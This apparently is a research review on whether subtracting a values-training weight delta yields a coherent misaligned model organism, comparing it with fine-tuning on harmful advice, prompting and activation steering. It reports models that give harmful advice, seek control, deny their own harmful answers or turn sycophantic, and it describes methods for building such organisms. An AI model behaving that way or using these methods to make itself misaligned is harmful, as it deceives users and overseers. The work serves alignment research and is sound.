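|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the high deltas lowered every score, as intended. For extraversion and neuroticism, the negated models scored even lower than the models trained to be low. But subtracting the low deltas, which should have raised the scores, lowered them too. The paper describes these results as increases, which is true only in comparison with subtracting the high deltas.

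Averaged over the five traits, subtracting a delta lowered the score by about 1.0 point. Choosing the high or low version changed the size of that drop by only about 0.45 points in either direction. The deltas contained some information about each trait's direction, but most of the apparent reversal came from something the high and low deltas shared.

The negated models replied with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, and Sun and colleagues concluded that subtraction had also harmed the ability to hold a natural conversation. A model that won't describe itself as outgoing, anxious or curious could score low on all of those traits. Adding the deltas worked far better, with scores following the coefficient closely (a correlation above 0.9) at strengths up to twice the original delta.

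Liang and colleagues did report the expected inverse effects when they used negative coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness, with separate scoring models as judges. However, their delta was the difference between a model trained towards each preference and one trained against it. Writing τ₊ and τ₋ for the deltas of those two models, subtracting the combined delta gives

θ₀ − (τ₊ − τ₋) = θ₀ − τ₊ + τ₋

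The edited model therefore contains the whole delta from training on bad behaviour. That delta alone could produce the inverse effect, so the result doesn't show what subtracting the good delta would do.

### The experiment still to do

No published experiment seems to have subtracted a delta for good values from its starting model and checked whether the result was a coherent model with the opposite values. A good test would use a value the starting model holds only weakly and that has a clear opposite. One candidate is volunteering a product's drawbacks when recommending it.

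Researchers would train an instruction-tuned model on recommendations that mention drawbacks. They would also train a second copy on the same questions, with answers of the same length, tone and format that neither mention drawbacks nor deny them. Call the resulting deltas τ_value and τ_style. The study would then compare these edits over a range of λ, with several training seeds:

- θ₀ − λτ_value, the plain negation.
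- θ₀ − λ(τ_value − τ_style), which should leave style mostly alone.
- θ₀ − λτ_style, to show how much of any change comes from style.
- θ₀ + λτ_value, to confirm that the delta teaches what it should.
- A random change of the same size.

Wang and colleagues used the last two as controls in their audit of robots. The style control would reveal any change unrelated to values, as subtracting the low deltas did for personality.

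The test questions should distinguish a model that is indifferent to a value from one that holds the opposite value. Either model may leave out a product's drawbacks when a user asks for a recommendation. If the user then asks directly whether the product has a particular fault, the indifferent model should say yes, while a model with the opposite value would usually deny it fluently, even for kinds of products absent from training. The denial is evidence of the opposite value only if the model knows about the fault, which researchers could check by asking about it when the model isn't recommending anything.

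If honesty on the direct question fell only when the control tasks also failed, subtraction would have broken the model. If the negated model only stopped volunteering drawbacks, subtraction would have removed the trained behavior. Compute is not a major obstacle, since Liang and colleagues trained four preference models with eight billion weights each in about four hours on eight GPUs.

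## Is misalignment the mirror image of alignment inside a model?

Negation can produce a coherently malicious model only if moving the starting model's weights in the opposite direction to values training leads to bad conduct. It would if good and bad conduct were two ends of one axis inside the model. But a model might instead have two separate quantities: g, the strength of its good habits, and b, the strength of a malicious character. Suppose values training raises g by 2 and lowers b by 0.1, the starting model has g = 1 and b = 0, and the malicious character takes over once b reaches 1. At λ = 1, negation gives g = −1 and b = 0.1, so the model has lost its good habits but gained almost no malice. The malicious character would take over only at λ = 10, and the language and robot models in earlier experiments broke down at much smaller values of λ. With a single axis, b would always equal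 −g, so λ = 1 would be enough.

A language model can probably already play a villain. According to the persona selection model, it learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, use this account to explain emergent misalignment. They argue that harmful training answers are evidence that the Assistant is malicious or sarcastic, so training strengthens those traits everywhere. Sun and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned to have a personality trait with the starting model prompted to have it. The internal activations had a cosine similarity above 0.90, so fine-tuning seems to bring out characters that the model could already play. The account doesn't settle whether reversing the step that selected the Assistant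 would produce the villain, one of the many other characters, or no character in particular.

### Adding and subtracting bad traits

The main evidence for a single axis comes from *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, in which Gabriel Perin and colleagues added and subtracted edits for malice, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a judge model scored answers for each trait from 0 to 100. To make an ordinary delta, they used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to tell the model to show the trait, collected its answers and fine-tuned it on them.

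Adding the malice delta to Llama raised its malice score from 0.00 to 95.62. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.10% to 59.97%. Subtracting the same delta lowered the malice score from 95.42 to 8.59 and left GSM8K accuracy at 75.89%.

The two tests had different starting points, although their results look like mirror images. The second started at a malice score of 95.42 because the researchers used five system prompts, each paired with the same 20 questions, to tell the model to be malicious. Without those prompts, the unedited model scored 0.00. Subtraction therefore removed some of Llama's ability to act maliciously when told to. Like the toxicity rate for GPT-2, the malice score can't show an inversion.

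Perin and colleagues also built edits without any fine-tuning. They averaged the model's activations over answers that showed a trait and over answers that avoided it, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction s. They then changed selected weight matrices W by

W + α s qᵀ

where q is a list of numbers, calculated from W, that gives a positive result when multiplied by a typical input. The edit therefore pushes the matrix's output along s for a typical input, and a negative α pushes it equally far the other way. The symmetry at each edited matrix is true by construction. Whether behaviour is symmetric too depends on the rest of the network.

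Adding the training-free malice edit to Llama gave a lower malice score than the ordinary delta (63.26), but GSM8K accuracy stayed at 76.42%. Subtracting the edit cut the elicited malice score to 0.49. For hallucination, subtraction more than cancelled the effect of the system prompt. Llama scored 17.03 with no instruction to make things up, but only 1.85 after subtraction with the instruction in place. A model could get that score by being more accurate or just by not committing to an answer.

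The most useful results come from tests on which the unedited model had room to move both ways:

| Test | Edit added | Unedited Llama | Edit subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement (malice edit) | 45.7 | 50.1 | 55.5 |
| Truthfulness (hallucination edit) | 35.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Sycophancy about language research | 97.9 | 95.3 | 92.1 |
| Sycophancy about philosophy | 94.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 |
| Sycophancy about politics | 82.7 | 83.5 | 75.3 |

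All but one of these changes went in the expected direction, and several are nearly equal and opposite. These results support an axis over a short distance, where the slope term in the earlier expansion dominates, but they provide little evidence about its far end. A model that scores 92 for sycophancy after subtraction is still very sycophantic, and nothing like one that contradicts its users.

Some other properties can be steered in both directions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that reversing a sentiment vector in a small Gemma model reversed which sentiment the model favoured. The original vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, and the reversed vector had 0.21 and 0.72. But positive and negative sentiment are both common in ordinary writing, so the model was trained on many examples of each. Character traits respond less evenly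 to steering. In one of the models that *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examines, steering greatly strengthened hostile or exaggerated traits such as anger, while traits the model showed by default had little room to increase.

The side effects of Perin and colleagues' edits also fit badly with a single axis of good and bad. Here are the elicited scores for Llama after subtracting one training-free edit at a time:

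| Edit subtracted | Malice | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Malice | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 |
| Hallucination | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 |
| Sycophancy | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 |

Subtracting the malice weight changes almost eliminated malice but barely changed hallucination. The hallucination edit had broader effects, perhaps because it changed 17 layers while the other two edits changed six. System prompts elicited all three traits, so an edit that made the model less responsive to system prompts would also lower all three scores.

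Adding and subtracting the same weight difference also damaged models unequally. Perin and colleagues tested a contrastive method that fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a trait and another to avoid it, then scales up the difference between their weights. They chose each coefficient for how well it worked when added, and reversed its sign for subtraction. Adding the hallucination difference to Llama cut GSM8K accuracy from 77.10% to 36.09%. Subtracting it cut accuracy to 0.30%, although the model still scored 64.21% on MMLU. In Qwen, GSM8K accuracy was 76.72% after adding the malice difference and 15.69% after subtracting it.

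All of these experiments subtracted bad traits. Adding bad values works well, and if good and bad values lay on a single axis, subtracting good values would be the same thing. But Liang and colleagues' deltas from opposite kinds of preference training were only partly opposed, and Sun and colleagues' deltas for opposite personalities pointed in similar directions.

### Losing alignment and gaining a bad persona

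Fine-tuning might make a chat model misbehave by moving it back towards the pretrained model it came from, so that it loses what later training taught it, or by strengthening a specific bad persona. Drake and Eberstadt measured both effects in Qwen2.5-32B. Their alignment direction is the chat model's average activations minus the pretrained model's, and their persona direction is the average activations on misaligned answers minus those on aligned answers.

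They fine-tuned the chat model on either insecure or secure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. For each result they calculated the cosine between the model's overall shift in activations and each of the two directions:

| Fine-tuning | Cosine with alignment direction | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | about −0.8 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
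| LoRA, secure code | about −0.8 | about 0 | 0.1% |
| Full, insecure code | about −0.8 | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Full, secure code | about −0.8 | −0.07 | 0.2% |

All four models' shifts pointed backwards along the alignment direction to about the same degree, but only the model that also moved towards the bad persona became broadly misaligned. The alignment and persona directions were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 or 0.06 depending on which model's activations were used. At that angle, moving a model ten units backwards along the alignment direction moves it only about half a unit along the persona direction, either towards the bad persona or away from it.

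This counts against subtracting a whole chat-training delta, since the alignment direction is roughly that delta's effect on activations. It is weaker evidence about a narrow values delta, because the alignment direction includes everything that chat training changed, even the chat format. The researchers fine-tuned without that format, which would push any model backwards along the direction. When they tried a direction specific to refusals, the harmless secure-code LoRA model moved further than the insecure-code one. The ranking of the models by persona cosine is more reliable than the sign, because the cosines depend on which answers the researchers measure. On an independent set of answers, even the insecure-code LoRA model moved slightly away from the persona, though less than the secure-code one did.

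Negation would move the weights past the pretrained model, and none of these models went that far. Because the directions are perpendicular, negation is unlikely to produce a misaligned model, but activations could change in ways that a linear extrapolation doesn't predict.

Good and bad conduct are at least partly linked inside a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) breaks activations down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text, and compares them before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and assistant identity all became weaker. However, most of the features with the largest changes had little to do with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure, prompt format or particular words. Becoming misaligned may well involve losing some empathy, but losing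 empathy doesn't necessarily make a model try to hurt people.

### One bad persona or several

Even if negation did move a model away from good values towards something bad, it may be able to reach several different bad characters. Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions of models misaligned by training on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They first rescaled the activations so that directions in which all answers vary a lot would not dominate the comparison. After rescaling, the code and medical personas had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the insecure-code training with different seeds gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain most of the difference between personas.

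The rescaling reduced the cosine between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf found much more in common, using a different measure and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Training on medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations of three models in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

There is also evidence of shared machinery. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three models trained on the same kinds of advice, each with three billion weights. They looked for the attention heads (small units that move information between words) that did most to push activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the starting model's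 heads would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. The test used only nine prompts, but it suggests that different misaligned models rely partly on the same components. Restoring the starting model's heads removes a bad trait by undoing part of the fine-tuning. It doesn't show what those heads would do if someone kept changing their weights in the same direction, past the starting model's values.

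The two sets of results may be compatible, since the same heads can carry different signals. Misaligned models also differ in their behaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A researcher who subtracts a values delta hoping to get a broadly misaligned model has no obvious reason to expect one of these patterns of behaviour over another.

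### Pushing away from the bad persona

If alignment and misalignment were opposite ends of one axis, adding a persona direction should make a model worse and subtracting it should make the model better. The evidence supports the first prediction reasonably well, though the effects are small. Drake and Eberstadt took the persona direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. Misaligned answers rose to 2.83%, compared with a baseline of about 1.1% for random directions. On twenty new questions the rate was 6.3%, compared with 3.4% for a random direction. A fourth training run produced too few misaligned answers to extract a direction.

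The effect of a persona direction depends on the model it is added to. When the researchers added the same direction to the original chat model, none of 800 answers to the usual questions were misaligned. A second persona direction, built from that chat model's own activations, raised the rate to 11.5% at the same strength. Subtracting a values delta would usually start from a chat model, so even if subtraction moved activations towards some bad persona, the model might not act on it.

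Moving away from the persona worked in one experiment and backfired in another. In a model that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had made misaligned, removing the persona direction from the activations cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the persona during that fine-tuning, the trained model became more misaligned:

| Model | No push | Pushed away from the persona | Pushed in a random direction |
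|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size. The paper's term for this result, "inversion", means only that the effect has the opposite sign from the expected one.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the push. Suppose fitting the bad advice requires moving 3 units towards the persona, and the researchers push the model 2 units the other way. Training then has to supply 5 units, and all 5 remain in the weights once the push stops. Negation has no training step that could compensate like this, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that subtracting a bad delta will make a model worse. But it does show that reversing the sign of an intervention may not reverse its effect if training continues. Pushing towards the persona during full fine-tuning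 of the 32B model on insecure code left misalignment at 0.50%, the same as with no push.

Nadaf got the expected result by removing the persona directions during training instead of pushing against them. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Training could gain nothing by moving further along the blocked directions, which may be why it did not compensate. The fine-tuning method and model size also differed from Drake and Eberstadt's, so the comparison is loose. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, perhaps because giving reckless advice is part of the same persona.

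The misalignment Nadaf studied can't just be the absence of the Assistant, because it still fell to zero when Nadaf removed only the part of the persona that did not overlap with the Assistant direction, which marks how strongly a model plays the Assistant. The persona directions did overlap substantially with that direction (an average cosine of 0.565), which seems to support a single axis from Assistant to villain, but the removal result shows that such an axis can't fully explain the misalignment.

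Nadaf tried to remove the persona from three published models that were already misaligned by subtracting the part of the fine-tuning weight change that corresponded to the persona directions. This did not remove the disposition. Broad misalignment did not clearly fall more than the narrow bad advice did in any of the three models, and the subtracted part made up only 0.3% of the weight change.

Another edit blocked the weights from writing along the persona directions. When Nadaf then injected the persona into the edited model's activations, misalignment reappeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. Nadaf also re-extracted the persona from the edited model, and about 97% of it lay in the directions the edit was supposed to have cleared.

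Weight subtraction may still be able to remove a bad persona. Nadaf used a simple method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and these overlapped with the actual misalignment change about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in other weight directions, which Nadaf constrained during training but never edited afterwards. Perin and colleagues also converted activation directions into weight edits, and theirs strongly suppressed bad traits, but only traits that a system prompt had switched on. A persona trained into the weights may be harder to remove than one induced by a prompt.

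Training a misaligned model on good data doesn't always fully reverse the changes inside it either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a model became misaligned after training on insecure code. When researchers retrained it on correct health advice, the feature most associated with a toxic persona weakened but did not return to its original level.

### Do misaligned models have a consistent character?

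A model could give many harmful answers without having a stable bad character. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. They also asked 350 questions ten times each and counted how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful:

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful at least once in ten tries |
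|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six models behaved badly, but the first three described themselves as bad and the other three described themselves as good. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if its answer was harmless and only 14% if it was harmful. The split also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly perpendicular within every model. Training can apparently change one without changing the other much.

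A model that describes itself as good could still have a coherent bad character, because a competent liar would describe itself that way too. But every model was more likely to give a harmful answer at least once in ten tries than on a single try, so each model answered some questions harmfully on some tries and harmlessly on others. A single deceptive character would explain the false self-descriptions, but it wouldn't by itself explain this inconsistency.

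In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested whether harmful training damages the ability to play any character consistently. They asked models to adopt 100 different personas and rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, with ten repeats of each. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, but only to 48%.

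Answers also became less repeatable. Across four model families, a repeatability score fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The two kinds of training differed more in how widely answers varied. After secure-code training, answers that varied usually did so by a single point. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and statement, compared with two after secure-code training and none before fine-tuning.

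None of the four families showed a statistically detectable loss on a sample of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o still followed simple formatting instructions perfectly. So a model can keep its knowledge while its characters become cruder and less stable. The researchers assigned the personas they tested, so the model's default character could be more stable. Researchers who checked a negated model only for fluency and MMLU performance would miss this damage, and could mistake an unstable model for one with a coherent malicious character.

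### What reversing the sign can be expected to do

Subtracting a values delta from its starting model should first weaken whatever tendencies the training strengthened. If the starting model already had some of the trained value, it should lose part of it, and its refusals may weaken too. The experiments support this part of the mirror-image idea. Subtracting more of the delta will most likely produce a model with no consistent leaning, and then a broken one.

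This is probably because of the answers that values training makes less likely. Training on good answers alone makes them more likely and makes whatever the model would otherwise have said less likely. For a chat model, that is mostly ordinary answers that are a little less careful or less candid. Subtraction returns probability to those answers, and only a small share should go to malicious ones. Shahriar and colleagues subtracted a delta from training on pairs of good and bad answers and did not get a consistently unsafe model, although that approach ought to be more promising because the training directly makes bad answers less likely.

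Subtraction could still produce a coherently malicious model if values training moved the model away from a bad persona as well as towards good conduct. Researchers can check this before subtracting anything by running the starting model and the values-trained model on the same answers, measuring the shift in activations, and calculating how much of it points away from several known persona directions. They would then do the same for a model trained only on the style of the good answers. If both models moved away from the personas by the same small amount, researchers would have little reason to expect malice from subtracting the values delta. A larger shift in the values-trained model would make the experiment worth running, although even a large shift might not change behaviour, since Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction had no effect on the chat model.

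## How do negated models compare with other deliberately misaligned models?

Researchers can already make a misaligned model in four other ways: fine-tuning it on narrowly harmful data, using preference training to favour bad answers over good ones, prompting it to misbehave, or adding a vector to its activations. Negation is worth using only if it improves on these methods in some useful respect, such as the data it needs, control over the strength of the misbehaviour, side effects, coherence, or how long the misbehaviour lasts.

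### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

The strongest alternative to negated models comes from research on emergent misalignment. The first experiments trained models on insecure code and produced poor model organisms. The most misaligned open one gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and only 69% of its answers were coherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Each example paired an innocent question with a harmful answer written by GPT-4o. The new organisms, which set the standard for negated models to beat, were misaligned up to 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time.

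All nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned on every dataset, although Gemma was harder to misalign. Even a Llama model with one billion parameters reached 9% misalignment with 95% coherence. Full fine-tuning also caused misalignment, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

The smallest edit that worked was a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. It produced 9.5% misaligned answers with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data, and over 99.5% of answers stayed coherent. A rank-one change can push a matrix's output along only one direction, so a coherent bad character can be a very small weight change away from an ordinary chat model. This may be because, as Nadaf argues, the fine-tuning activates a persona that the model already has. Weight changes are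 thus precise enough to produce such a character, and when negation fails to produce one, the values delta probably points in the wrong direction.

The misbehaviour also spread well beyond the training topic. About 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. One commenter objected that the training data and the test questions are still similar, because both are requests for advice in English, and that generalising from code to advice had proved hard. The researchers replied that going from the wrong vitamin to a pyramid scheme or a murder is a large change of subject. The objection matters little for a comparison with negated models, which would be tested on the same questions. But there are only eight questions, and several invite financial advice, so the 40% is not a general rate of misbehaviour.

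Negation avoids the main drawback of training a model to be misaligned, which is the need for harmful datasets. Readers of the post worried that web scrapers would collect these datasets, and the researchers then compressed the files to make that less likely.

### Prompting and activation steering

Prompting needs even less data than negation. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with activation steering on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B and a judge that scored answers from 0 to 100. On misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, telling the model to play the part scored 69.4, while steering with a vector calculated from 200 examples per behaviour scored 71.3.

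Across all 50 behaviours, steering produced much less coherent answers than prompting (an average score of 49.3, compared with about 88), and the answers were also much less relevant to the question. These averages may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. As the strength rose, the target trait became stronger and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Misaligned behaviours peaked at lower strengths than personas or habits of style.

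A fairer test compares the methods at equal coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) did this in three small models. With coherence held at 80, the usual kind of steering vector, a difference between average activations, gave trait scores of 46 to 75, while the paper's best method gave 87 to 99. With coherence matched to that of prompting, the usual vector scored 29 to 35 and the best method 62 to 77. Much of the coherence lost in earlier steering experiments was therefore avoidable.

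*Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models towards six extreme personas and back towards neutral behaviour. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when steering towards the extremes. Most of the successful subtractions in earlier experiments removed toxicity or malice, which may be the easier direction, whereas subtracting a values delta would have to push the model towards misalignment.

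Prompted models have two drawbacks as organisms. First, their misbehaviour is less specific. Szablewski and colleagues found that prompted organisms showed their quirk in up to 12.5% of answers where it did not belong, compared with at most 1.0% for organisms made with any of seven training methods. Second, prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so researchers can't use a prompted model to test whether retraining removes a flaw from the weights.

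### Five things to measure

A misalignment rate and a coherence score leave out much of what makes an organism useful. Wang and colleagues, whose method of blending models came up earlier, propose five measurements, four of which compare the organism with its starting model:

| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often the flaw appears when it should, and how often it appears on matched questions when it should not |
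| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, and on questions from the organism's own field |
| Chat quality | A judge's scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations |
| Natural reasoning text | Whether a judge can tell the organism's written working on maths problems from the starting model's |
| Natural activations | Whether the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary web text can be decoded into words about the flaw |

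The score for reasoning text is 2(1 − d), where d is the judge's accuracy. A judge that can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. An accuracy of 77% gives a score of 0.46.

Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier model organism projects. All of them reported results on the first criterion, but none reported results on all five. Turner and colleagues measured the behaviour and coherence, which is part of chat quality. Their organisms set a high standard on these two criteria, but their performance on the other three is unknown.

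### How training damages organisms

The 80 damaged organisms described earlier are small Gemma models from a suite called Pando. Each follows a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. More complex rules did more damage. Organisms with the simplest rules kept 89.6% of their chat quality, while those with the most complex rules kept 79.6%.

The damage came largely from supervised fine-tuning, which the suite's creators had used to train the organisms. When Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 on the same rules with DPO, a form of preference training, the judge's accuracy at recognising the organisms' reasoning fell from about 77% to 53–58%, close to guessing.

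They found the same pattern in organisms of their own, which were Llama 3.1 8B models with one of three medical biases. The models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. This is how much of the starting model's medical accuracy they kept, counting only organisms that had properly learned the bias:

| Training | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
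|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 74% | 89% | 79% |
| DPO | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| DPO, then blended with the starting model | 92% | 98% | 97% |

It isn't clear why DPO does less damage. It has a built-in penalty for moving away from the starting model, but adding a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the damage. The usual version of DPO, however, rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so both can become unlikely. With that version, 43% of the age organisms' answers and 70% of the race organisms' were unusable, and the biases mostly failed to appear. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer fixed this.

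Mixing ordinary chat data into the training, as other researchers had recommended, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The model organisms picked up the style of the chat data. With one dataset, 11.1% of their written solutions used bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5% for the starting model. Subtracting a values delta could also change a model's style, and a judge could detect missing bullet points as easily as extra ones.

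### Blending is safer than extrapolating

The blending method takes a weighted average of the starting model and the organism:

θ(q) = (1 − q)θ₀ + qθ_target

with q between 0 and 1. This is the same as θ₀ + qτ_target, where τ_target is the delta from training on the flaw. At q = 0 the flaw is absent and the model is undamaged, while at q = 1 both the flaw and the damage are at full strength.

Blending is useful because it can reduce the damage faster than it weakens the flaw. In one organism with the age bias, the biased answer appeared at least as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below the required rate only at q = 0.6 or less. As q fell, the organism's medical accuracy rose from 82% of the starting model's to 97%. But blending often weakens the bias too much. Only 13 of 135 blended organisms built to have the age bias still met the requirements for it, compared with 8 of 36 unblended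 ones. The flaw also doesn't change in proportion to q, so q = 0.5 doesn't give half the bias.

Negation uses the same straight line but goes past one end. With blending, researchers have tested the models at both ends and know that one has the flaw, so they only have to find a point in between where enough of the flaw remains and most of the damage has gone. Researchers using negation know only that the starting model works, and have to hope that the flaw appears further out and before the damage does.

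Blending can't rescue a damaged negated model either, because

(1 − q)θ₀ + q(θ₀ − λτ) = θ₀ − qλτ

The result is just a negated model with a smaller coefficient, so researchers who have already tested a full range of λ would gain nothing from it.

### Does the damage change what auditors find?

Damage matters partly because interpretability tools may not work equally well on damaged and undamaged organisms. Wang and colleagues tested nine methods of recovering the hidden rule on the Pando organisms, before and after retraining. The logit lens, a common tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour, improved most on the organisms that regained the most general ability. Changes in the four measures of damage accounted for 25% of the variation in how much it improved, beyond the effect of rule complexity. Only one other tool's improvement was significantly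 linked to these changes, and that result depended on a few organisms.

A simpler analysis of the original organisms had suggested a much broader link, with most of the methods working better on more capable organisms, but the researchers traced this to the rules themselves. Simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them, and the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. The organism's general knowledge could not have affected one of the methods, which used only ten of the organism's yes/no answers. The comparison before and after retraining avoids the problem because it compares each rule with itself.

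In the medical organisms, an interpretability tool revealed more about the race bias in organisms that had kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in organisms that had kept more chat quality (−0.40). Damage can therefore make a flaw either easier or harder to find, so researchers who tested a detector on a damaged negated model wouldn't know which way to correct the result.

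### The dispute over "fried" organisms

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, found damage in three more groups of model organisms: models trained to play characters, models that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and models from the AuditBench collection, which have hidden flaws. Most did well on MMLU but were worse than their starting models at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text.

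The note also measured how consistent each model's preferences were with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost every organism scored well below its starting model. This would be a serious defect in an organism meant to represent a misaligned agent with consistent goals. A coherence judge that reads one answer at a time would not detect it.

Some AuditBench models had more obvious faults. One that was trained to defer to users failed to use its reasoning format correctly in 44% of cases, which its starting model never did. Others repeated their training data. Of 18,584 answers from models trained on invented documents about a fictional AI system, 15.2% mentioned that system or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such answers, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the model's hidden flaw as an established fact.

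Several replies disputed the word "fried". One of AuditBench's developers said the team had trained these models without reasoning, in a new format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. The team's main results also used different models. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, that the drops on MMLU were small, and that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic or flattering to follow precise instructions. They accepted that the flaws were more obvious than they should be for testing audits.

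These objections weaken the evidence on reasoning and instruction-following, but they don't explain the leaked training data or most of the loss of consistent preferences. Another group replied that it had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms.

How much the damage matters depends on the model organism's purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which make a safety method's job as hard as possible; natural ones, which show how a failure could arise in realistic training; and constructed ones, which deliberately contain the thing under study. A negated model could be a worst-case or constructed organism, but not a natural one, because no developer would subtract a model's values training by accident. One advantage over the AuditBench models would be that a negated model could not leak a description of its flaw, because a dataset of good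 answers contains none.

### How long the misbehaviour lasts

Researchers often train model organisms further, either to see whether training removes the flaw or as part of an audit. An organism that loses its flaw after any further training is of little use for either purpose. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that audits based on fine-tuning may erase the deception they are meant to measure, making a method appear to have succeeded.

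The same can happen to good behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on Claude-written answers reflecting a philosophy of impermanence. That training had reduced how often the model chose murder or escape in fictional scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained the models on ordinary questions with answers written by Qwen. At the worst point, a model that had been trained only on the example answers had lost 88% of the improvement, while one that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

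Training on the Claude-written answers had also lowered the model's score on hard science questions. Mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated questions from the start prevented most of this loss and kept the good behaviour. Researchers planning to subtract a values delta should probably do the same. Otherwise the delta will include the change that caused the loss, and because of curvature, subtracting that change could well do more damage instead of restoring the lost ability.

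Whether a flaw persists also depends on the type of flaw and on the later training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested methods that train a model to give consistent answers. Two of them reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of runs, but all of them increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

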